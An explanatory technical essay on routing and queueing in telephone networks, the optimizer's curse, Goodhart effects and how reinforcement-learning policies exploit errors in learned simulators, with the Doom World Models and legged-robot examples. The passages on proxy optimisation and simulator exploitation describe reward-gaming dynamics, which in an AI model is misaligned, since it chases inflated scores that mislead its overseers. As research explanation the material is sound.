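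Real networks are uneven, and the evidence for them comes from simulation. In 1988, Gibbens and colleagues simulated networks of 5 and 14 nodes to check a mathematical model of DAR. In the smaller network, the blocking the model predicted for every pair of cities fell within the simulation's 95 per cent confidence limits, both at normal load and with one or two pairs overloaded by 10 per cent. In the larger network, which used part of the traffic of British Telecom's main network, the model and simulation agreed from 5 per cent below the planned load to 10 per cent above it, even when the network blocked only 0.03 per cent of calls. These tests show that engineers could predict how DAR would behave, which helps in sizing links, but they do not compare DAR with other schemes.

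The same paper does compare them in an example about international calls. Two British switches send calls abroad through four gateway exchanges in London. Calls to the smallest of three destinations can use only one gateway, calls to the middle one can use two, and calls to the largest can use all four. Each switch's average loads to these destinations are 50, 200 and 4,000 calls respectively, and the links have enough circuits to keep blocking at about 1 per cent. The researchers then changed the loads or the circuits, for instance by raising one switch's load to the largest destination by half, or by removing half the circuits between one gateway and that destination. For each scenario they searched again for the best fixed proportions for dividing the calls among the gateways. DAR with a fixed first-choice gateway did as well as these proportions under a variety of loads. A version with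 no fixed first choice did slightly worse.

The optimiser had a great advantage in this comparison because it used the true average loads after each upset, whereas a real planner would have used the old ones. But its fixed proportions could not respond to which circuits were free at a given moment. DAR used a small amount of live information about this, which made up for its lack of information about the averages.

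An optimiser that has both a correct model and the current state can beat DAR. *Bounds and policies for dynamic routing in loss networks* derives routing rules from a series of linear programs. In computational experiments, these rules outperformed both DAR with trunk reservation and the rule of choosing the least busy detour. In symmetric networks, the best of them came within 2.5 per cent of a bound on what any policy can achieve.

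Other comparisons depend on which routes each rule can use. Kelly describes a test on a network whose outlying exchanges each connect to two or more core switches. As randomly chosen links failed one after another, a scheme based on DAR's principle lost fewer calls than the best possible routing within the core, and its losses were closer to the Erlang bound than to those of the core routing. But the core routing had to bring each call into and out of the core through one set switch, while the DAR-based scheme could also use the others, so much of its advantage must have come from the extra routes.

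Mitra and Seery (1991), in *Comparative evaluations of randomized and dynamic routing strategies for circuit-switched networks*, compared DAR with trying routes in a precomputed order. They used a six-node network with data from a realistic one, and compared revenue and performance when links failed. Trunk reservation was important under every method, and they then developed hybrids of the two approaches. Eshragh's thesis, *Dynamic Routing in Circuit-Switched Non-hierarchical Networks* (1989), found that fixed routing did better in test networks designed for fixed routing. A rule that finds spare capacity helps little when planners have already matched circuits to expected demand and calls arrive as planned.

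Searching harder for a route can even make service worse. For the London gateways, Kelly contrasts DAR's principle with crankback, the retrying that DNHR used. Crankback keeps sending calls to gateways whose outgoing links are full, so calls that have no other gateway get poor service. Under crankback, adding circuits can increase the number of lost calls, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

### Why a link keeps a few circuits back

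DAR's second step rejects some detours that would fit. RTNR also used this rule, called trunk reservation. It helps because a detoured call uses two circuits, each of which could have carried a direct call.

Gibbens and colleagues choose the reserve by counting lost revenue on one link. If direct calls arrive at rate λ₁ and detoured calls at rate λ₂, and a reserve of r circuits leads the link to block fractions B₁(r) and B₂(r) of them, the best r minimises

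λ₁B₁(r) + ½λ₂B₂(r).

The factor of one half reflects the two circuits that a detoured call needs. For a link with 100 circuits and an average direct load of 84 calls, which alone would give 1 per cent blocking, the formula can be worked through for the worst case, in which there is no end of detoured calls trying to get in:

| Circuits reserved | Direct calls blocked | Value of calls carried (direct = 1, detoured = ½) |
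|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 2 | 28% | 79.8 |
| 5 | 11% | 86.0 |
| 9 | 4.8% | 87.2 |
| 15 | 2.2% | 86.4 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 85.3 |

With no reserve, detoured calls take every circuit as soon as it becomes free. A reserve of nine circuits performs best, but any reserve from 6 to 15 performs within 1 per cent of it. Reserving too few circuits does much more harm than reserving too many, which does little because fewer blocked direct calls partly make up for the extra idle circuits. Gibbens and colleagues also found that performance was fairly insensitive to the size of the reserve as long as it was not too small.

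The best reserve also changes slowly with the load. On the same link, it rises only from 4 circuits when there are almost no detoured calls to 9 when their number is unlimited. A link five times as large needs a reserve of about 12 circuits when detoured calls are rare. Gibbens and Turner suggest about half a dozen on a link that carries several hundred calls. Someone does have to set this number in DAR, but an engineer who misjudges the traffic and sets it 50% too high will barely notice the difference.

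### Networks that get stuck

Without a reserve, detours can make a network lose more calls. Gibbens, Hunt and Kelly, in *Bistability in Communication Networks*, studied a network of 11 cities with 120 circuits on each link and an average load of 115 calls between each pair of cities. If the network dropped each blocked call at once, it would lose 5 per cent of calls. When it tried one randomly chosen detour for each blocked call, it lost 12 per cent.

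A short equation explains the increase. Let B be the fraction of links that are full, ν the direct load on each link and C its number of circuits. Then

B = E(ν + 2νB(1 − B), C),

where E is Erlang's formula. A fraction B of calls overflow, and each of them tries two links, which accounts for the 2νB. A link receives such a call only if the other link on the detour has room, which accounts for the 1 − B. For this network the solution is a B of about 26 per cent. Just over half of the overflow calls find a detour, but by taking two circuits each they fill links that direct callers would have used, and those callers then overflow in turn. Kelly calculates that in such a network, at its worst, carrying one more direct call can cause the later loss of nearly two others.

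Under some loads the equation has two stable solutions, one with few full links and one with many. Gibbens, Hunt and Kelly found both in the same 11-city network when a call could try up to five detours and the load was only 100. In a simulation at a load of 100.5, the network became heavily blocked for a while and then returned to the lightly blocked state, although nothing about the callers had changed. If the load changes slowly, the state can also depend on whether the load has been rising or falling, so a network may remain congested after a rush has passed.

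Sam Olesker-Taylor's *Metastability in Loss Networks with Dynamic Alternative Routing* proves that, in networks with many high-capacity links, how long congestion can last depends on α, the load on each link divided by its capacity. When α is below about 0.937 or above 1, the effect of the starting state fades quickly, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of links. Between those values, the time grows exponentially with the number of links, so a large network that starts out congested will in practice stay congested. Mathematicians call such a long-lasting but not permanent state metastable.

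At a load of 95 per cent of capacity, for example, very large links would lose almost no calls without detours. With detours, the outcome depends on how many links are already full. If fewer than about 7 per cent are full, that share falls towards zero. If more are full, it rises to about 21 per cent and stays there, and the network loses nearly 8 per cent of its calls.

Olesker-Taylor proves that trunk reservation cures this, whereas letting calls try several detours widens the range of loads at which it happens. The necessary reserve depends on α but not on the size of the links or the network, so it becomes a negligible share of capacity as links grow. The reserve used in the proof is very generous, about 400 circuits at 95 per cent load, because the aim was to show that a fixed number suffices, not to find the smallest one. The model also simplifies DAR in an important way, because each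 overflow call tries a new random detour instead of a remembered one.

Given these results, simplicity probably doesn't explain DAR's performance. Random detours without a reserve are even simpler, and they can do worse than no detours at all. DAR's designers needed a good mathematical model to discover that the rule required a reserve, but once they had added one, the switches could run the rule without the model.

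### Two queues and a wrong estimate

A system small enough to work out by hand shows the same contrast between a plan and a reaction. Jobs arrive at random, an average of 12 a minute, and a dispatcher sends each one to one of two servers. From past records, the dispatcher estimates that the first server can finish an average of 10 jobs a minute and the second 6. Job lengths vary at random.

Suppose the dispatcher fixes in advance what share of jobs goes to each server. In standard queueing theory, a server that receives λ jobs a minute and can finish μ has an average of λ ÷ (μ − λ) jobs waiting or in service. The total across servers is smallest when each server's spare capacity, μ − λ, is proportional to the square root of μ. Dividing the 4 jobs a minute of spare capacity this way gives the first server 2.25 and the second 1.75. The dispatcher therefore sends 7.75 jobs a minute to the first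 server and 4.25 to the second, and the system holds about 5.9 jobs on average.

Suppose that the first server's true rate is 7.5. It receives 7.75 jobs a minute and finishes 7.5, so its queue grows by about 15 jobs an hour and never reaches a steady state while the plan stays in force. Meanwhile, the second server is idle nearly 30 per cent of the time. The two servers together can still finish 13.5 jobs a minute, more than the 12 that arrive. If the dispatcher learned the true rate, it could choose a new fixed split that would keep the system stable, with about 16 jobs in it on average.

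A dispatcher who sends each job to whichever server has fewer jobs needs no estimate of the servers' speeds. When the first server slows down, its queue lengthens and new jobs go to the second. The two queues therefore stay about equal, so when one is long, both servers are busy and together finish 13.5 jobs a minute. Only 12 arrive a minute, so long queues shrink and the system stays stable.

The second dispatcher has live information about the queues that the first never sees, so the comparison is not a fair test of simplicity. A dispatcher who kept the fixed split but measured each server's output every few minutes would soon notice the slow server and correct the plan. Joining the shorter queue is also not the best use of the live information when the estimates are right. With three jobs at each server, a new job would finish in an expected 0.4 minutes at the faster server and 0.67 at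 the slower, but a rule that only counts jobs treats the two as equal. Knowing the rates would help the dispatcher choose between them, as long as the dispatcher also kept watching the queues.

### Stabilising any load that can be stabilised

A theorem by Tassiulas and Ephremides extends the idea well beyond two servers. Their 1992 paper, *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, considers queues whose servers cannot all work at once. Their motivating case is a radio network where neighbouring links interfere, so only certain sets of links can transmit together. Their rule, now known as MaxWeight, multiplies each queue's length by the rate at which its link could serve it, then activates the permitted set with the largest total. If one link has 8 packets waiting and a rate of 1, and an interfering link has 3 packets and a rate of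 3, MaxWeight serves the second because its product is 9, compared with 8 for the first.

MaxWeight keeps the queues stable under any arrival rates that some policy could handle with a little to spare, and it does so without knowing those rates. The proof follows the sum of the squares of the queue lengths, V = Σ q(i)². If queue i receives λ(i) packets per step on average and gets service μ(i), the average change in V over one step is at most

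K + 2 Σ q(i) × [λ(i) − μ(i)],

where K is a constant. Since the load is feasible, some fixed timetable of permitted sets gives every queue more service than it needs, by a margin ε. Someone would have to know the arrival rates to write that timetable. But MaxWeight makes Σ q(i)μ(i) as large as possible at every step, so its total is at least as large as the timetable's, and V changes on average by at most K − 2ε Σ q(i). Once the queues are long enough, V tends to fall. The ideal plan appears in the proof, but nobody has to compute it.

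The rule needs the service rates but tolerates some errors in them. For example, if the estimate for one link is always twice the true rate, the same argument works with that link's square counted double in V, and the queues remain stable. This adjustment doesn't work for an error that depends on which other links are active, such as interference that the model leaves out. So even with this rule, a structural error can do damage that a wrong parameter does not.

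Stability is also a modest goal, since it means only that queues do not grow for ever. The proof limits the average total queue to K ÷ 2ε, so a network with a tenth of the spare capacity may have queues ten times as long. When packets cross several links, the rule compares the queues at the two ends of each link and sends packets only towards the shorter one, so queues have to get shorter at each step towards the destination. Over a route of ten links, that can mean about 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 packets waiting, even when traffic is light and a packet could have gone straight through. The guarantee also assumes that the set of traffic flows stays the same. In a large radio network, the best permitted set of links at each step can be very hard to compute.

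## Why can more optimisation against a wrong model give a worse real result?

A search that keeps the policy with the highest simulated score tends to keep one whose score is too high. Each candidate's simulated score is U = V + X, where V is its score in the real system and X is the simulator's error. A policy can reach the top through a high V, a high X or both. So even if the errors average zero across the candidates, the winner's error is usually positive.

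Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved it for business decisions, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short version of the proof. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really best. Then

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

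The first step holds because no true value exceeds V(b), and the second because no estimate exceeds U(a). The right-hand side is the error for an option that doesn't depend on the estimates, so it averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side, the disappointment with the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more.

With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the errors' standard deviation, and with ten it is 1.54 times. It shrinks when one option really is better than the rest. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper mistakenly gave 0.22 for this case. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to an error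 in their simulation model.

Errors do less harm when the options share them. Suppose two equally good options are each overestimated or underestimated by one unit, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the option with the higher estimate falls short of that estimate by half a unit on average. If the two errors always match, the average shortfall is zero.

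### A hundred candidates and one simple rule

Suppose an engineer scores 100 policies in a simulator. The policies' true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the simulator's errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all the values and errors are independent and normally distributed. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top policy's simulated score is about 5.6.

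Only part of that score is real. For normal variables, the expected true value of a policy with score U is

U × s² ÷ (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. Here the fraction is 1/5, so the winner is worth about 1.1. If experience in the real system shows that a simple rule is worth 1.5, the simple rule is the better choice on average. The winner beats it only about one time in three, although about seven of the 100 candidates are better than the rule and the best of them is worth about 2.5. The simulator is too inaccurate to pick them out.

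Multiplying each score by this fraction is a simple case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. If every candidate's error has the same spread, the correction doesn't change the ranking, but it reduces a score of 5.6 to an expected value of 1.1. If the spreads differ, the ranking can change. A policy that scores 5 with an error spread of 2 has an expected value of 1.0, while one that scores 2 with an error spread of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6. A simple rule that depends on few estimated parameters may well have the smaller spread.

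Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the data instead of assuming it. But the 100 scores alone give only the total variance of 5. The scores would look the same if the true values had a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so the engineer also needs outside evidence of how large the errors are.

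### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a related quantity for robots. Their simulator has uncertain parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients. A designer draws n sets of parameters and gives each policy θ its average score over the n resulting simulators, Ĵₙ(θ). The simulation optimisation bias is

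b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where both maxima run over all policies. The first term is the score that the designer expects to see after optimising, and the second is the best score that any policy can really attain on average.

The bias cannot be negative. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any fixed policy. Averaged over samples, E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] is therefore at least the true expected score of any fixed policy, including the best one. This assumes that the sampled simulators are right on average. If they all leave out the same friction, the scores contain that error as well as the bias.

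Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who will be on either Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible. The only control, θ, is how far to stretch the spring. Suppose the height in metres is θ² on Mars and (θ − 2)² on Venus, and the two planets are equally likely. A designer who samples one planet will choose θ = 0 or θ = 2 and predict a height of zero. Half the time the person is on the other planet and flies to 4 metres, so the average is 2 metres. Setting θ = 1 would give 1 metre on either planet, which is the best attainable average. The simulation optimisation bias is the difference between this best average and the prediction, or 1 metre. The designer's setting averages 1 metre higher than the best attainable.

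Muratore and colleagues call the second shortfall the optimality gap. In the example with 100 candidates, the bias is 5.6 − 2.5 = 3.1 and the optimality gap is 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4. They add up to the winner's disappointment of 4.5.

Muratore and colleagues also prove that, on average, the bias never grows as n increases. If the engineer scored the 100 candidates on four simulators with independent errors and averaged the scores, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 2 to 1. The winner would score only 3.5, but its real value would be 1.8, enough to beat the simple rule.

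### When a longer search helps

None of this yet shows that more optimisation makes the real result worse. With normal, independent errors, it makes the result better:

| Candidates tried | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The overstatement grows four times as fast as the true value, but the true value still grows and passes the simple rule's 1.5 at around 1,500 candidates. An engineer with this kind of simulator who lost to the simple rule after 100 trials should have searched longer. The real result can fall with more searching only if the errors have a different pattern.

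### Rare, very large errors

Suppose the same simulator also has a bug that adds 20 points to the score of one candidate in a thousand, regardless of its true value. A search of 100 candidates usually includes none with this bonus, and the winner's true value averages 1.0. A search of 1,000 probably includes at least one, and the average drops to 0.6. At 3,000 candidates it is about 0.4. At a million it recovers to 1.4, because about a thousand candidates now have the bonus and the search picks the best-scoring of them.

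The recovery depends on the bonus having a fixed size. If errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger, a longer search keeps finding bigger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how the average V changes among candidates whose score V + X exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V falls back to that of an unselected candidate. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

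In the heavy-tailed case, an enormous score is most likely to come from one extreme error, which carries no information about the true value. With light tails, enormous errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires a high true value. Kwa and colleagues wrote about wrongly specified rewards for language models, but the algebra is the same when the error comes from a wrong prediction. The problem is a version of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect may not change steadily as optimisation increases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a "double descent" in numerical simulations with log-normal errors.

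If the errors are independent of the true values, selecting the policy with the highest score does at least as well on average as picking one at random, because a higher true value always improves a policy's chance of being selected. Kwa and colleagues note that this independence seems to fail in practice. When the policies with the most inflated scores are also bad, optimisation can do worse than no optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the expected true value falls without limit as the proxy score rises.

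### Errors that grow as the search moves away from the data

A simulator is usually most accurate near the conditions that engineers used to calibrate it. Suppose a planner calibrates a simulator of the 11-city telephone network described earlier while the network allows no detours. At any moment, 4.7 per cent of links are full, and the simulator keeps this share fixed. Both links of a detour then have room 91 per cent of the time, so each extra detour that a call may try cuts the simulated loss to about a tenth.

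In reality, detoured calls fill links that direct calls need. If B is the fraction of links that are full and a call may try k detours in turn, the equation used earlier for one detour becomes

B = E(ν + 2νB[1 − (2B − B²)^k] ÷ (1 − B), C),

and the fraction of calls lost is B(2B − B²)^k. Solving it for this network gives the last column:

| Detours a call may try | Calls lost in the planner's simulator | Calls lost once detours fill links |
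|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 20% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 29% |

The simulator is exact for the network without detours and becomes less accurate with each detour the planner adds. A planner allowed up to five detours loses more calls than one allowed only one, and both lose more than a planner who adds none. Repeating the search would give the same answer, so these losses are not due to bad luck.

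An optimum at the edge of a constraint is also risky because errors in one direction can do much more harm than errors in the other, even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose a planner wants to put as many jobs as possible through a server that is estimated to finish 10 a minute, and sends it 9.9. If the true rate is 10.5, the planner misses a chance to do slightly more. If it is 9.5, the queue grows by 24 jobs an hour, as it did at the slow server in the earlier example. The closer the planner pushes to the estimated limit, the smaller the overestimate needed to make the queue grow.

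### How much a small prediction error can cost

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far a policy's simulated and real scores can differ. Parikh and colleagues trace it to papers that Kearns and Singh and Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε in total variation. This means that one could run the two systems side by side from the same state so that they reach different next states with a probability of at most ε. For any fixed policy,

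|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γε ÷ (1 − γ)².

The formula comes from comparing a simulated run with a real run step by step. At each step, the chance that they diverge is at most ε. Once they diverge, their future rewards can differ by at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ), the maximum value of all the reward still to come. Adding up this possible loss over all steps, with later steps discounted, gives the limit. As a share of the highest possible score, it is γε ÷ (1 − γ), or roughly the one-step error multiplied by the effective horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps.

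With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and scores lie between 0 and 100. A 1 per cent transition error then limits the gap between simulated and real scores to 99 points, which excludes almost nothing. A more careful calculation, which allows the two runs to diverge only once, lowers the limit to about 50. A gap that large can occur if a machine earns one point per step but has a 1 per cent chance at each step of jamming permanently, and the simulator leaves jams out. The machine scores 100 in simulation and 50.25 in reality. For the lemma to guarantee a gap of no more than 1 point, the simulator's transition error would have to be about 0.01 per cent.

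Other results of this kind also depend on the horizon. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, find the same factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) in a bound on the error from treating similar situations as one. Parikh and colleagues show that if a system drifts only in its response to an action that the current policy never takes, the loss from keeping that policy can grow with the square of the horizon. For instance, a retailer who never tries a larger order collects no data on how much of that order would have sold.

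A policy can still perform well when the bound is loose, because the simulator's errors may not affect the reward, like the television static mentioned earlier, or may cancel out. But the lemma does show that a small one-step error does not by itself guarantee a good policy over a long horizon. The ε in the formula must also hold wherever the policy goes, whereas developers usually measure average accuracy on existing data. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can then reach repeatedly.

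A bound on the gap between simulated and real scores also limits how much worse an optimised policy can do than a simple rule. If every policy's simulated score is within Δ of its real score, the policy that scores highest in the simulator can be at most 2Δ worse in reality than any other candidate, including the simple rule, because its simulated score may be Δ too high and the other candidate's Δ too low. The bound is no help if Δ is 50 points on a 100-point scale, because 2Δ is then the whole scale.

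### When treating the model as exact is nearly optimal

In some problems, optimising against an estimated model works far better than the simulation lemma suggests. Control engineers often describe a system by the linear equation

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise,

where x is the state, such as how far a machine is from its target, and u is the action. The cost at each step is a weighted sum of squares of x and u. If the engineer knows A and B, the best policy is u = Kx, and a standard equation gives K. In practice engineers estimate A and B, and the simplest approach, certainty equivalence, is to compute K as if the estimates were exact.

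Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the estimates are within ε of the truth and ε is small enough, this policy's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant times ε². Halving the error therefore quarters the limit on this extra cost. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the data typically halves the limit. No simple rule can beat the optimised policy by more than this extra cost.

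The square appears because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. An error of ε in the model moves K by an amount proportional to ε, and a small step away from the bottom of a smooth valley raises the cost by roughly the square of the step. A one-variable example shows both the benefit and its limit. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step if nobody acts, each unit of action moves it by 1, and the cost is x² + u². The engineer overestimates the effect of the action and so acts too weakly:

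| Overestimate of the action's effect | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 117% |
| 75% | Unlimited: the deviation grows for ever |

While the model error ε is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the extra cost. Once the error is large enough, the policy no longer stabilises the system. Mania and colleagues note that certainty equivalence needs much more accurate estimates to guarantee stability than a method that allows for model error. However, the guaranteed limit on that method's extra cost is proportional to ε instead of ε².

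The linear problem also leaves little room for selection to favour policies that score too well in the simulator. Policies with nearly the same K have nearly the same simulator error, so the errors in a search over a hundred policies are not independent. Because the problem has only one minimum, a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong policy.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin for error

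John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* seems to contradict this result. Its full abstract is "There are none." In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the controller has only noisy, partial measurements, so it makes the best estimate of the system's state and takes the best action for that estimate. A margin is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. Engineers had recently proved that controllers that measure the whole state always have a useful margin. Doyle showed by a counterexample that this guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state.

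In the example, the system has two state variables and the controller measures one of them. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to the cost of acting, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if the action is stronger than the model assumes by more than a fraction

1 ÷ (d × f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

With q and σ close to zero, the margin is about 6 per cent. It falls to 1 per cent with both at 60, and to 0.01 per cent with both near 10,000. A motor 0.02 per cent stronger than its specification would then make the optimal controller unstable. Doyle remarks that engineers had often raised q and σ hoping to make their designs less sensitive, but in this example raising them makes the design more sensitive.

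Both results are true because the error that Mania and colleagues permit depends on the system. Their theorem, which also covers LQG, shows that the square law holds for each system if the error is small enough. Doyle shows that no single error is small enough for all systems. The permitted error depends, for instance, on how quickly the controlled system settles after a disturbance, and for Doyle's example it shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow. An engineer therefore can't tell from either result whether a given design is safe without working out the margin for that design, and Doyle also concluded that designers have to test their margins case by case.

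### Evidence from investment portfolios

Researchers can test the strong claim, that an optimised policy does worse in reality than a simple rule, more cleanly in finance than in most fields. A small investor's trades barely move prices, so researchers can replay the same recorded market under both policies, which AT&T could not do with its calls.

The standard optimiser, mean-variance optimisation, chooses the share of money to put in each asset to maximise the expected return minus a penalty for its variance. It needs estimates of each asset's average return and variance, and of how each pair of assets varies together. That makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simple rule, called 1/N, divides the money equally among the N assets and needs no estimates.

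A small calculation shows how the optimiser can go wrong. Suppose two assets both really earn 0.6 per cent a month more than cash, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent and a correlation of 0.9. Three years of data leave the difference between the two averages uncertain by about 0.37 percentage points, so estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 per cent would be quite ordinary. Given those estimates, the best portfolio for each unit of money holds 3.67 units of the first asset and bets 2.67 units against the second:

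| Portfolio | Predicted monthly return | True average return | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 1.9% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Equal shares | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

The optimised portfolio earns no more than an equal split between the assets and carries nearly twice the risk. Because the assets are so alike, the optimiser treats a small difference between their estimated returns as an almost safe profit, although the difference is only estimation error.

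In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, on seven sets of market data. They tested each model on data they had not used to fit it. No model was consistently better than 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation), on another measure of risk-adjusted return, or on the amount of trading required. Using parameters typical of the American stock market, the researchers calculated that the optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

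The study found only that the models were not consistently better, which is a weaker finding than that they were worse, and some models did do better on some data. The study also doesn't cover every kind of investor. *1/N and long run optimal portfolios* points out that the existing results concern people who plan one month ahead and care only about the mean and variance of their returns, and it tests longer horizons and portfolios that include bonds and property.

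Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, dispute the explanation. They argue that 1/N looks good because researchers estimate expected returns from short, rolling samples of recent data, which often produce implausible numbers. They find that optimised portfolios usually do better than 1/N when the estimates come from longer samples, or even when they are deliberately naive.

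Their reply fits the arithmetic of selection. In the example with 100 candidates, reducing the standard deviation of the errors from 2 to 0.5 raises the winner's true value from 1.1 to 2.2, above the simple rule's 1.5. The two sides disagree about whether investors can know in advance which estimates are good enough. Kritzman and colleagues believe that common sense about plausible returns helps a great deal. None of the models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested reliably beat equal shares, including several that experts had built to solve this problem.

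## How does reinforcement learning find a simulator's errors?

In the earlier example, the search could only pick the highest-scoring policy from a hundred fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning creates new policies during training, making each by slightly changing the last in whatever direction raised the simulated reward. Training can therefore find simulator errors that a hundred random policies would have missed.

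### How training reinforces an error

The process is a loop:

1. Engineers fit a simulator to recordings, or check it against them. The recordings cover the states that some earlier policy visited.
2. The training algorithm runs the current policy in the simulator. The policy varies its actions at random, so some runs stray into states that the recordings barely cover.
3. In those states the simulator's predictions are little better than guesses. Some are too harsh and some too generous.
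4. Training reinforces whatever earned more reward, so generous errors attract the policy and harsh ones repel it.
5. The new policy spends more time where the simulator is generous, and the loop starts again.

No real measurement enters after the first step, so nothing in the loop corrects the simulator.

Suppose a simulator of a walking robot predicts ordinary steps accurately but greatly overestimates how well a lunge works. At first the robot lunges 1 per cent of the time, so the simulator would be right 99 per cent of the time when tested on recordings from this stage. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a lunge by 1.5, then after 12 rounds the robot lunges more than half the time, and the simulator, though unchanged, is wrong more than half the time.

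Engineers usually test a simulator on recordings they did not use to fit it. This does not help much if the same policy produced the fitting and test recordings, because neither set covers states that only a later policy reaches.

Training also requires more of the simulator than most tests do. In a typical test, the simulator predicts the next state from a real recorded one, but in training it starts each prediction from its own previous prediction, often for a hundred steps or more. An early error can push the run into states unlike the recorded ones, where later predictions are worse.

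A policy exploits a model error when it gains simulated reward from a feature of the simulator that the real system lacks. "Exploit" does not imply intent here. A policy can also do poorly in the real system because it never practiced something the simulator left out, so a poor result alone does not show exploitation.

### Monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration using a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the player scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely on the network's predictions and tested it in the actual game.

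In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that such tricks were easy to find because the controller could read the network's internal memory as well as its predicted frames.

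They made the tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the predictions. A setting called the temperature controls how much:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random scores 210, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better than random play. Besides exploitation, one reason was that at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller had no danger to learn from. At 1.15 the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller trained in it beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. Finding that setting took trials in the actual game, because the simulated scores were highest at the worst setting.

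Robotics researchers have since found similar errors in learned simulators of physical tasks. *WoVR* (2026) shows a simulator that predicts a successful grasp when the real robot fails on the same attempt.

### A robot that had never seen a fall

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) traced the loop in more detail, using a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, 50 times per simulated second. Each state has 45 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt and the angle of every joint.

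The developers had released their code, one trained copy of the network, and a 10,000-row recording of 200 seconds of walking, in which the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs exactly matched those of the released code, and trained new copies on the recording.

Singh had no robot, so the final test took place in a separate physics model, built by hand. The developers' own walking policy fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes, which suggests that the physics model is a reasonable stand-in. Policies that had learned to walk inside the neural networks did much worse:

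| Policy | Falls in the physics model | Distance from the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own | 1 of 80 episodes | 1 (the reference) |
| From the released copy, first trial | 10% of episodes | 1.9 times as far |
| From three rebuilt copies | All 80 episodes | 6.6 to 7.9 times as far |

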